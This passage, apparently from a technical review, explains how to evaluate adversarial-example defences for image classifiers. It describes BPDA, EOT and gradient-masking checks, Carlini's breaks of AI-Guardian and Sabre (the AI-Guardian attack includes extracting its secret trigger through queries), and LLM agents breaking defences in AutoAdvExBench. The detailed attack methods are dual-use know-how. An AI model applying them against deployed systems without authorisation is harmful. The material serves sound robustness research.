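Athalye and colleagues also used the identity function for JPEG compression. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts rising at the same pixel value. At a pixel value of 0.66 with ten digits, the first six ramps are rising, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients at those six digits. A network with thermometer encoding but no adversarial training had kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack, and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

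BPDA substitutes the smooth function only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the model's output, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is only approximate.

A different fix works for defences that purify an image through a long optimisation loop, where the gradient exists but vanishes or explodes. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing a smooth function h that produces only images the purifier leaves unchanged. The attacker can then leave the loop out of the calculation and follow the gradient with respect to z.

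### Expectation over Transformation

Against a random defence, EOT averages the gradient over several runs at each PGD step:

1. Draw several random settings of the defence.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image under each setting.
3. Average the gradients.
4. Take a step using the average, then draw new settings.

Suppose five draws give gradients of +0.5, −0.2, +0.4, −0.1 and −0.1 at one pixel. The average is +0.1, so the attack should brighten the pixel, but an attack using a single draw would darken it three times out of five.

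Ten draws per step were enough for Athalye and colleagues to break stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The new draws in step 4 are important because images made with a fixed set of random patterns can fail on others. This happened when the designers tested random resizing and padding by attacking several patterns at once but keeping the same ones throughout. If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

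Averaging can also help against a deterministic model whose loss jumps between neighbouring images. Pintor and colleagues detect this by measuring the loss at 100 random points within 0.001 of an image, and flag the model if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. K-winners-take-all is one defence with this problem. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch signals on or off. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of each image, used more steps and kept the best result, which reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%.

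### Gradients that point the wrong way

A gradient can be nonzero and the same on every run, yet lead away from adversarial examples. To check, the evaluator can move the image a very small distance along the gradient and the same distance against it. The loss should rise along the gradient and fall against it. If it doesn't, the code is probably computing the gradient incorrectly, as happened with a defence called Sabre. If the loss rises over tiny distances but falls over the distances the attack uses, the gradient is correct but misleading.

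Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found misleading gradients in a model with no randomness and no non-differentiable component. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, using a very low learning rate (around 10⁻⁶) for at most one pass through the data. The front end hardly changed the images, but it made the combined model resistant to gradient attacks. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

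| Attack | Without the front end | With the front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Not run | 75% |
| Square, a black-box attack | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from the loss | 3% | 5% |
| PGD with BPDA | Not run | 0% |

The unbounded-attack test revealed the problem, since the accuracy of the models with front ends did not reach zero at a budget of 1. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults by tracing the gradients of a similar model with a larger classifier, and found nothing unusual. No values were infinite or undefined, and only 10–30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01.

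The better clue was that estimated gradients produced a much stronger attack than exact ones. Exact gradients usually work better, as they did on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, where accuracy was 42% under exact gradients and 53% under estimated ones. An estimate compares the loss at two separate points, so it may skip over small-scale structure that makes the exact gradient misleading.

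For BPDA, the researchers treated the front end as the identity function and used only the classifier's gradient. This also worked when they combined three such models and chose one at random for each query. That ensemble kept 74% accuracy under Square and 64% under estimated gradients, but only 3% under BPDA. An evaluator who relied on black-box attacks to detect masking would have missed most of the ensemble's vulnerability.

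### Results of the six indicators

Pintor and colleagues use six indicators. Three are the checks described above for unfinished attacks, lost successes and unstable losses. The other three detect gradients that are zero or unavailable, attacks that fool a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself, and unbounded attacks that fail. They recommend checking the gradients and the stability of the loss on a few images before running the full attack, and running the unbounded attack last, if the other checks have not explained the failure.

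They tried the indicators on more than 15 models, including malware detectors and an audio classifier. An undefended image classifier and an adversarially trained one raised no alarms. The table lists seven defences whose original evaluations did raise alarms, and shows how many of ten images an unbounded attack failed on for each defence.

| Defence | Original accuracy | After repairs | Unbounded failures | Main repair |
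|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | 10 | Logits instead of probabilities |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | 4 | Averaging over noisy copies |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | None flagged | EOT |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 3 | More steps |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% | 8 | Sign of the gradient, more steps |
| JPEG compression with a distorted output layer | 74% | 1% | None flagged | BPDA |
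| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% | 10 | A loss that avoids the rejection class |

The unbounded attack exposed the problem in five of the seven defenses. The other two showed different signs. With random transformations, the loss was unstable, and with JPEG compression, the attack fooled the model only without the compression.

Pintor and colleagues also examined six recent models with strong reported robustness. Unbounded APGD failed on 2 to 10 of the ten images, depending on the model, and none of the other five indicators detected a problem. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

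Other results suggest that this conclusion was too broad. Three of the six models were trained with unlabeled data, HYDRA and adversarial weight perturbation. At 8/255, their accuracy under Pintor and colleagues' better attack was 55%, 57% and 59%. Yu and colleagues list accuracies of 59.5%, 57.1% and 60.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, for networks trained with the same methods, so AutoAttack did not expose a large overestimate. Pintor and colleagues' evaluation did overestimate the accuracy of a fourth method, MMA training, at 47% compared with 39.8% under AutoAttack. Yet the unbounded attack had failed on only two of the ten images tested on this model, the fewest failures among the six models.

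## Two published defences that failed the test

A reader can sometimes apply the unbounded-attack test to a published defence without running any code, if its evaluation includes very large budgets. Nicholas Carlini did this with AI-Guardian (2023) and Sabre (2024), two defences published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference. Both evaluations included results that no useful classifier could achieve, and Carlini's attacks then cut both defences' accuracy to 0%.

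### How AI-Guardian works

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a network and activated by a particular pattern, called a trigger. Backdoors are usually a way to attack a model, but Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2024) describe using one to protect a model in *AI-Guardian*, a poster on their 2023 paper.

The defender chooses three secrets: a set of pixels, a pattern to paste over them, and a shuffled order for the labels. Training teaches the network to give an ordinary image its true label, and to give the same image with the pattern pasted in its shuffled label. Suppose the shuffle turns 3 into 7. To classify a picture of a 3, the system pastes in the pattern, the network answers "7", and the system translates this back to "3". If f is the network, t pastes in the pattern and P shuffles the labels, the system's answer is

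g(x) = P⁻¹( f( t(x) ) )

An attacker who knows f but not the secrets can find a change that makes f classify the 3 as an 8. The system pastes in the pattern before it classifies the image. Zhu and colleagues found that the pattern usually overrode the attacker's change. They reported that the average attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 3.2%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell by only 0.9%. They acknowledged that the owner must keep the trigger secure and that the defence has no theoretical guarantee.

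### AI-Guardian's impossible results

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) compares the published evaluation with the 2019 checklist. The table lists the reported attack success rates next to those of a perfect untargeted attack.

| What the attacker may change | Reported success | Success of a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.75 (MNIST) | 20% | At least about 88% |
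| Every pixel by 1.0 (MNIST) | Under 10% | 100% |
| Every pixel by 2.0 | At most 30% | 100% |
| The central 90% of the image, freely | Under 15% | Almost certainly far higher |

A budget of 2.0 is twice the pixel range, so it permits every image, as a budget of 1.0 already does. As with any defence that depends on a key, the secret trigger doesn't prevent the swap. The attacks therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 70% of the images. A later blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), gives the largest budget as 2.5 instead of 2.0, which permits the same images.

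The experiments may well have produced these numbers, since a weak attack can have any success rate. But the numbers cannot be correct estimates of how robust the model is.

The two MNIST results are also inconsistent with each other. The success rate of the attack (APGD) fell by more than 10 percentage points when the budget rose from 0.75 to 1.0, so at the larger budget it missed adversarial examples that it had found at the smaller one.

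The claim about the central 90% is different because the attacker can't change the border. The attacker therefore can't turn one image into another with a different border, and the swap argument fails. A model could in principle resist every change to the centre by classifying images from their borders alone. For this reason, Carlini called the result "exceptionally unlikely" rather than mathematically impossible in the 2023 paper.

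The blog post calls it impossible when discussing MNIST, where almost every digit lies entirely within the central 90%. "Impossible" is nearly correct for that dataset. If a 3 and a 7 both have completely black borders, the attacker can turn one into the other by replacing the centre, and the existence proof applies to that pair. The weaker wording is safer for photographs, because a border of sea or sky may carry some information about the class.

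A reviewer could conclude from these figures alone that the attacks were far too weak to support the reported robustness. But an attacker with a budget of 0.25, the one AI-Guardian's designers had used for MNIST, can't replace a digit or turn it grey, so the figures could not show the defence's true accuracy at that budget, and measuring it required a better attack.

### Recovering AI-Guardian's secrets

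Other departures from the checklist suggested where to look for a weakness. Carlini found that the AI-Guardian paper neither reported an attempt to extract the secrets by querying the model nor argued that this would be difficult. AI-Guardian's designers had argued that the trigger exists only on the server, so an attacker would have to hack the server to get it. They also reported on their poster that existing methods for detecting backdoors and reconstructing a model's inputs had failed to recover the trigger.

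Carlini recovered all three secrets without access to the server. The attacker needed a copy of the unprotected network f and the logits that the defended system returned for chosen images, both of which AI-Guardian's threat model allows.

The system is weak because each secret affects its outputs in a recognisable way. The pattern covers certain pixels, so changing one of those pixels in the input never changes the logits. Checking every pixel of an MNIST image takes 785 queries. The label shuffle is visible in f itself, because training made it unusually easy to push an image of each class towards its shuffled label. Once the attacker knows the covered pixels and the shuffle, an optimiser can adjust a guessed pattern until a copy of the system produces the same logits as the real one.

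Carlini tested each stage of the attack on 100 newly trained models, and every stage recovered its secret perfectly each time. Once the secrets are known, AI-Guardian is an ordinary network that a white-box attack can follow from input to output. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on all 100 models and on the official models the designers had released.

The paper's introduction describes a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, but its evaluation reports an accuracy of 0%. The attack also made the official models output a preselected label 92% of the time, so the 8% is probably the share of cases in which this targeted attack failed. A targeted attack can fail even when the model's answer is wrong, for example if the attacker wants a 3 to be classified as an 8 and the model answers "5". The 0% is therefore the figure comparable with other robust accuracies.

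AI-Guardian's designers released their source code, discussed the defence with Carlini and acknowledged that the attack succeeded. Returning only labels would have blocked this particular attack, which needs the logits, but the reported success rates at 1.0 and 2.0 would still have been impossible.

### Sabre's accuracy at a budget of 0.5

Sabre filters an image to remove an attacker's changes, then passes a reconstructed version to a classifier. Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented it at the 2024 conference. The full title of their paper describes the two steps as "adaptive spectral filtering and input reconstruction".

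Sabre's reported accuracy at ε = 0.5 was also impossible. The grey-image argument limits accuracy at that ε to the share of the largest class, which is 11.35% on MNIST. Carlini's paper on Sabre gives the reported accuracy as about 92.66%, while the blog post describes a graph for MNIST that shows over 60%. Even if the lower figure is right, the attack missed adversarial examples for about half the images.

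Sabre's code includes an option for randomness, but this doesn't raise the maximum expected accuracy when every test image becomes grey. For the grey image, a randomised model assigns the ten labels probabilities that add up to 1. Its expected accuracy is therefore the average of the classes' shares of the test set, weighted by those probabilities, which can't exceed the largest share.

Another warning sign in the evaluation was visible without a large-budget attack. In one comparison, Sabre's accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras attributed the increase to the defence removing noise from its inputs. That might explain why the altered images were easier to classify, but the evaluation is still flawed. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, which would have brought accuracy down to 83%, so the attack used was weaker than no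 attack.

### The unnecessary BPDA wrapper

The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to Sabre's whole filtering step. BPDA is meant for components without a usable gradient, but the filter had one, so BPDA replaced correct gradient information with an approximation. The line specified no substitute function, and the usual default is the identity, which treats the filter as if it did nothing.

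A small example shows how this can stall an attack. Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the classifier's loss has a gradient of +0.3 at the first filtered pixel and −0.1 at the second. BPDA with the identity passes these gradients back to the original image unchanged, so PGD brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01. Their average stays the same, so the classifier's input doesn't change. The true gradient is (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = +0.1 at both pixels. If PGD followed it, both pixels would brighten by 0.01, which would raise their average by 0.01 and the loss by about 0.002.

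Carlini removed the wrapper and ran the attack for more steps, and Sabre's accuracy fell to 0%. The ceiling at ε = 0.5 had shown that the evaluation contained a serious error, but not that the error was in this line. It also could not rule out that Sabre was robust at small budgets and the attack failed only at large ones.

### The revised versions of Sabre

When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and supplied a new version with a component that their paper had not described. They considered the omission acceptable because the component was not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if the defence is insecure without the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component is unnecessary, the original version should have withstood the attack.

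An incomplete release could explain why the first version was so easy to break, but not the accuracy at ε = 0.5, because the ceiling on accuracy applies to every version of the defence.

The new version rounded pixel values, and the evaluation lacked the BPDA wrapper this required. Carlini added one, again by changing a single line. The attack then succeeded on 21% of MNIST images, a much smaller effect than before, although Carlini describes the remaining accuracy as below baseline levels.

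The rounding may account for the difference. The code sets how coarsely to round based on the expected attack budget. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, it rounds every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white). If the attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, the defence rounds it back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 returns to 1. The attacker can flip only the grey pixels, which in MNIST are mostly at the edges of the strokes. This gives the model some real protection at 0.3, but none against the solid grey image at 0.5.

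The same formula offers much less protection on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, it rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, and about 63% of possible values are close enough to a rounding boundary for the attacker to push them across. Each value that crosses changes by 0.1 after rounding, more than three times the budget. Diallo and Patras told Carlini that the revision needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

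Carlini spent six weeks trying to get that adjustment, sending six emails and asking the conference's program chairs for help. He received neither code nor a description, and published the blog post and the first version of the critique on 6 May 2024. Diallo and Patras supplied the new code later that month as a patch of about 300 lines. Carlini broke it by disabling one line during the attack, which brought accuracy back to 0%. A fourth version of the code also failed, with accuracy falling to 4%. The critique reached its final form on 1 July 2024.

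Each revision needed its own attack because a changed defence is a new model. The impossible figure discredited the published paper's evaluation and gave reviewers good reason to distrust a revision tested with the same tools, but it could not show how accurate that revision was. A new accuracy-perturbation curve extending to 0.5 or beyond would have let readers repeat the test.

### Checking the figures with a language model

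Carlini also gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and asked it to assess Sabre's evaluation. GPT-4 identified the accuracy of 92.66% at ε = 0.5 as impossible. This required little knowledge of adversarial attacks, because the checklist states that no model can beat random guessing at that budget, and GPT-4 only had to find a number in the paper and compare it with that rule.

This is one success on one paper, and later studies of language models as reviewers have had mixed results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. With an ordinary reviewing prompt and only the text, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numerical contradictions and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends. A prompt that emphasised verification raised Pixtral-Large's overall text-only detection rate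 from 14% to 25%, so telling a model what to check can help.

Stronger models do better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on 26 mathematics and computer science papers and found more than half of their 29 known errors in equations or proofs in a single pass. Checking a robustness curve against a known ceiling is usually simpler than checking a proof, provided the model can read the values off the graph.

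Breaking a defence takes more than noticing an implausible result in its evaluation. GPT-4 wrote all the code for the attack on AI-Guardian, but Carlini supplied the ideas, corrected some of the bugs and thought that writing the code by hand would have been faster. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could break defences on their own, given each defence's paper and code. The best agent broke 21% of the 51 real-world implementations, which included three versions of Sabre. Another agent broke 75% of a separate set of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real ones.

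## Defences that passed the test and were still overestimated

An attack can pass the unbounded-attack test and still miss most of the adversarial examples within a small budget. At ε = 1, the attack may use any valid image that the model labels wrongly. At ε = 8/255, each pixel value must stay within a band 16/255 wide. For a CIFAR-10 image with no values close to black or white, the permitted region is (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the space of all images. An attack that finds errors somewhere in the full space may miss those in that region.

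### A one-dimensional example

A hypothetical model takes a single number from 0 to 1 as input. Its answer is correct between 0.10 and 0.32 and wrong everywhere else. The original input is 0.30, so the nearest error is 0.02 away. The attacker's loss, the wrong logit minus the true one, is −2 at the original input and positive wherever the model is wrong.

The loss rises steadily to the left of the input and crosses zero at 0.10. To the right, it falls slightly until 0.305, then climbs steeply and crosses zero at 0.32. PGD uses only the slope at 0.30, so it moves left, away from the nearest error.

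At ε = 0.031, with steps of ε/4, PGD reaches 0.269 after four steps and stays there. The model is still correct at 0.269, so the evaluation counts the input as robust, even though the model is wrong at 0.325, which is also within the budget. At ε = 1, the same rule gives steps of 0.25. The first step takes the input to 0.05, where the model is wrong, so the attack passes the test.

Trying more budgets would not reveal the problem. PGD begins to succeed once the budget exceeds 0.20, ten times the true distance, and the resulting curve falls to zero as it should. The gradient is also nonzero and the same on every run, and it is correct, since a tiny step along it raises the loss.

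Random starts would help here, because PGD finds the error from any starting point to the right of 0.305, and about 42% of the permitted interval lies there. But images have thousands of pixel values. If an attack needed a starting value in the right 42% of the interval for each of 20 pixel values independently, a random start would work about three times in 100 million.

### Imbalanced gradients

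In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found this problem in real image classifiers. An attack that maximises the difference between a wrong logit and the true one can make progress by raising the wrong logit or lowering the true one. Suppose that at one pixel the gradient of the wrong logit is −0.2 and the gradient of the true logit is −0.5. The gradient of the difference is +0.3, so the attack brightens the pixel, even if darkening it would lead to the nearest error. If the true logit's gradient dominates at many pixels, PGD may keep lowering the true logit without getting a wrong logit above it.

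Ma and colleagues designed an attack called Margin Decomposition to avoid this. It follows only one of the two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then uses the full difference for the remaining 80. The next restart begins with the other term.

The attack was tried on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 defences. Four of these were also checked for all five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and none showed any. The table gives the success rate of PGD at ε = 255/255, followed by each defence's accuracy at 8/255 under three attacks. At 8/255, PGD used 100 steps and five restarts.

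| Defence | Unbounded success | PGD | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 100% | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature Scatter | 100% | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 100% | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 100% | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

PGD overestimated the accuracy of all four defences by at least 20 percentage points. They were at least 15 points more accurate than an ordinary adversarially trained network under PGD, but 8 to 10 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The ordinary network scored 45.32% under PGD and 44.45% under AutoAttack.

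More computation did little to correct the error. Running PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts on 1,000 images reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy only from 68.64% to 64.10%. An evaluator who doubled the number of steps and saw little change would have concluded that the attack had converged. Sampling 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed found no adversarial examples.

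The unbounded attack probably succeeded because it could leave the region where the gradients were imbalanced. Ma and colleagues observed this with FAB, a minimum-distance attack that first searches for a misclassified input at any distance and then moves back towards the original input. Its first steps outside the small budget reduced the imbalance, which tended to grow again as the attack moved back. Raising the budget can therefore remove the imbalance that makes the result at 8/255 wrong.

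Adversarial Interpolation is also the defence that failed the test in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different versions of the test. In particular, a random start at 255/255 may have helped Ma and colleagues' attack reach 100%.

Three of the four defences used label smoothing, which trains a model to spread part of its probability evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this shrinks the gradients of the wrong logits, so they trained networks with and without it. For an adversarially trained network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under Margin Decomposition, accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it, so the apparent gain of almost 6 points was entirely due to PGD being the weaker attack.

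### Parametric Noise Injection

Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights. Each weight v becomes v + αη, where η is a new random number on every run and α is a noise level that the network learns during adversarial training. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) reported that the defence showed none of the five warning signs and kept its advantage over ordinary adversarial training as the number of PGD steps increased. The paper concluded that random gradients were not the main source of the defence's robustness.

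Popovic and colleagues tested this by averaging the gradients over 25 noise draws at each step (EOT). They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, both with and without the noise. The table gives accuracy under 10 steps of PGD for the version that learns one noise level per layer.

| Budget | Without noise injection | With noise injection | With noise injection, under EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
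| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At a budget of 4/255, the noise seemed to add almost 10 points of accuracy, but under expectation over transformation (EOT) the network with noise was more than 6 points less accurate than the one without. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, noise type and budget that Popovic and colleagues tried, including six with a transformer.

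Popovic and colleagues' scoring may explain part of why the random network scored below the noise-free one. They restarted each attack five times and kept the strongest result, which gives a random model several chances to make a mistake. But they used the same number of restarts with and without EOT, so the restarts can't explain the drop from 60.60% without EOT to 44.50% with it. The counterexample is also weaker because they relied on the original evaluation to show that the five signs were absent, but attacked networks they had trained themselves.

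A defence with noisy gradients can pass the unbounded-attack test. Suppose the loss changes roughly in proportion to each pixel, all pixels matter equally, and noise leaves a one-step attack with the correct sign at only 55% of them. The wrong signs at the other 45% cancel most of the progress, so the attack has 55 − 45 = 10% of the effect of a perfect one, which has every sign correct. At a budget of 8/255, it is only as strong as a perfect attack at 0.8/255, but at a budget of 1 it matches a perfect attack at 0.1, or about 25/255, which is enough to fool most networks on nearly every image.

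If an attack needs perturbations ten times larger than necessary, it stretches the accuracy-perturbation curve sideways by a factor of ten. When the true distance to the nearest error is below 0.05 for every test image, measured accuracy still reaches zero by 0.5. The curve has the right shape and endpoint, but the accuracy measured at 8/255 is the true accuracy at a tenth of that budget.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

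*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that copies an image at four resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and feeds all the copies to one network. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers then each score the classes.

A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It first adjusts them so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes one of the higher scores for each class, but not the highest. It might take the third highest, for example. If five layers give "dog" adjusted scores of −1, −2, −3, −6 and −8, the result for "dog" is then −3. An attacker who wants to raise this result gets a gradient only from the layer that supplied the −3. Once that layer's score passes −2, another layer supplies the third-highest score and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this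 switching to make attacks harder.

They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) at 8/255, without adversarial training. The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which already averages gradients over random draws. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 images, so its standard error was about 4 percentage points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also started from a uniform grey image and followed the defended model's gradients towards a chosen class, which produced convincing pictures of recognisable objects. Each picture is in effect a successful targeted attack that isn't restricted to small changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the general hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret.

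Their own experiments give a reason to doubt that inference. They also obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers by building the attacker's change as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. Those classifiers had no defence, so the pictures came from the way the attack combined resolutions. The defended model combines resolutions in its input layer, which may affect the gradients in the same way. If so, large, smooth changes can look meaningful even if the gradients are a poor guide to the small changes that matter at 8/255.

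Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was very unlikely. As part of their evidence, they removed or reordered the two adjustments in CrossMax. For an ensemble of ten networks at 4/255, the chosen order gave 22% accuracy and the alternatives gave 0% to 4%. This shows that the order matters, but the same pattern would appear if the chosen order masked gradients better than the alternatives did.

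In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), a team including Carlini and Tramèr then attacked the defence and traced severe gradient masking to both its randomness and its ensembling rule. In their corrected evaluation of February 2025, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

The first version of the evaluation reported 4% on CIFAR-10, but a bug let the attack exceed its budget. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's image and allowing a further change of 8/255. By the fourth round, the largest change was about 30.5/255, and after 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

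That limit is about 0.63. At that size, by the grey-image argument, accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be at most 10%, however robust the classifier is at 8/255. The bug had made a bounded evaluation nearly unbounded, so its low result was little evidence about the defence. Measuring the distance between each final image and its original would have exposed the error.

Fort argues that the defence still has meaningful robustness. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version, measured with attacks that respect the budget. But the original paper had reported 46% to 48% for its best CIFAR-100 models without adversarial training, and about 51% with it, so even by Fort's figures the original evaluation appears to have greatly overestimated robustness.

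Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a real error. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly agreed with the model that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. If a small change alters what people see, the model's new answer may be reasonable. But we can't tell from two selected images how often this happens, and it would have to happen very often to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

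### Compression defences cleared at a larger budget

*Keep It Real* tests models that compress and reconstruct an image before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and uses a large-budget attack to argue that some of these defences are robust. If a model consistently fails at high budgets, the paper argues, its accuracy at lower budgets is more likely to come from real robustness than from gradient masking.

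The table gives accuracy under 400 steps of PGD. Hyperprior and CRDR are learned compression models, and CRDR has a setting for how realistic its reconstructions look.

| Defence | No attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 79.20% | 78.92% | 77.84% |
| JPEG | 71.02% | 0.26% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.14% | 7.68% | 0.26% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.02% | 19.22% | 1.30% |

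The researchers judged that Hyperprior was masking its gradients and that the other defences were not. The result at 16/255 was not enough to prove this, because 16/255 is only about 0.06 and a robust model could in principle keep its accuracy there. In a further experiment, replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.58%, so the real gradients were no more useful to the attack than noise. A second experiment used BPDA, with a network trained to imitate the compression, and reduced accuracy to 0.98% at 4/255.

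The verdict on CRDR is less secure. In the study's own results, 10 steps of PGD reduced the low-realism version's accuracy to 3.84% at 16/255, which looks like a near pass. But its accuracy at 4/255 was 16.24%, more than twice the 7.68% that remained after 400 steps, so the 10-step attack had missed many adversarial examples at the smaller budget.

For the high-realism version, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 400 reduced accuracy at 4/255 from 36.10% to 19.22%. Most of the study's other comparisons used 10 steps, including one in which CRDR scored 35.88% and appeared to rival diffusion-based defences.

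The argument also assumes that changing the budget changes only the size of the search region and doesn't affect masking. Yet the study reports that at 16/255 the imitation network sometimes gave better gradients than the real model, and suggests that masking increases as images become less natural. If masking can grow with distance from the original image, it may also shrink, as the imbalanced gradients did for FAB.

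The researchers acknowledge some masking in CRDR. Its loss around attacked images varied about six times as much as the plain classifier's. The variation was similar at both realism settings, which supports their narrower claim that realism doesn't make masking worse. This similarity doesn't show how much of the remaining 19.22% a stronger attack would remove.

### The five signs as a certificate

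Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that their five signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". Recent papers on spiking neural networks still use the signs to certify defences.

A neuron in a spiking network sends a pulse only when its accumulated input crosses a threshold. The jump between no pulse and a pulse has no useful derivative, so training and attack software uses the derivative of a smooth function instead, much as BPDA does. The strength of a gradient attack therefore depends partly on which function is used, and an evaluator has more reason than usual to suspect the gradients.

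Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, introduced a training method for such networks and reported that it passed all five checks. With adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network had 44.38% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The evidence for two of the checks is weaker than the list of ticks suggests:

- For the unbounded attack, they state that accuracy fell sharply with the budget and reached 0% "under several settings". The check requires 0% at a budget of 1 for every model. A setting that did not reach 0% either used a smaller budget, and so did not test the sign, or failed.
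- For random sampling, they argue that FGSM and PGD continued to find adversarial examples. The sign concerns the images on which those attacks failed, and detecting it requires random samples around those images.

Their standard PGD attack also used only seven steps of 0.01. They found that accuracy kept falling with more steps before levelling off, so the seven-step result overestimated accuracy under the same attack run for longer.

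*MPD-SGR* (2025) presents another spiking defence and relies on different evidence that the robustness doesn't come from obfuscated gradients. In its tests, black-box attacks did less damage than white-box attacks. But the black-box attack used examples made on a substitute network, which may transfer poorly. If the white-box gradients are also misleading, both attacks are weak, and the comparison shows only which is weaker. All four defences with imbalanced gradients passed this check.

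*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one type of undefended spiking network was about as resistant to attack as several leading defences, and linked this to sparse gradients, which are zero for most pixels. A zero may mean that a pixel has no influence on the answer, which is real robustness, or that the replacement derivative hides its influence. The study checked the size of the gradients to rule out this masking, but imbalanced gradients can have a normal size and still point the wrong way, so the robustness may be overestimated.

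After their counterexample, Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT, which averages gradients over random draws, to the checklist. They warned that even then "not all cases of obfuscated gradients may be perfectly covered". The original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere supports this warning, since it already averaged gradients in this way and still overestimated the defence's robustness.

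### The unequal weight of a failure and a pass

Call an evaluation unreliable if it greatly overestimates accuracy at the small budget. By Bayes' rule, each test result changes the odds that an evaluation is unreliable as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(result | unreliable) / P(result | reliable)

Passing the test is weak evidence that an evaluation is reliable, because many unreliable evaluations also pass. Reliable evaluations should rarely fail, so a failure is strong evidence that something is wrong. An attack that can find nearly all the errors within 8/255 should also find one when it may use any image, unless a fault affects only large budgets.

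Among the seven repaired defences in the study by Pintor and colleagues, the unbounded attack failed on five, or 71%. Adding the four defences with imbalanced gradients and Parametric Noise Injection, all five of which passed the test, lowers the share to 5 of 12, or 42%. These shares are rough because the cases are not a random sample, and researchers chose several of them to make a point, but they are plausible values for a calculation. The table starts from a 50% probability that the evaluation is unreliable.

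| Unreliable evaluations that fail | Reliable evaluations that fail | Probability of unreliability after a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 2% | 97% | 23% |
| 42% | 2% | 95% | 37% |
| 42% | 20% | 68% | 42% |

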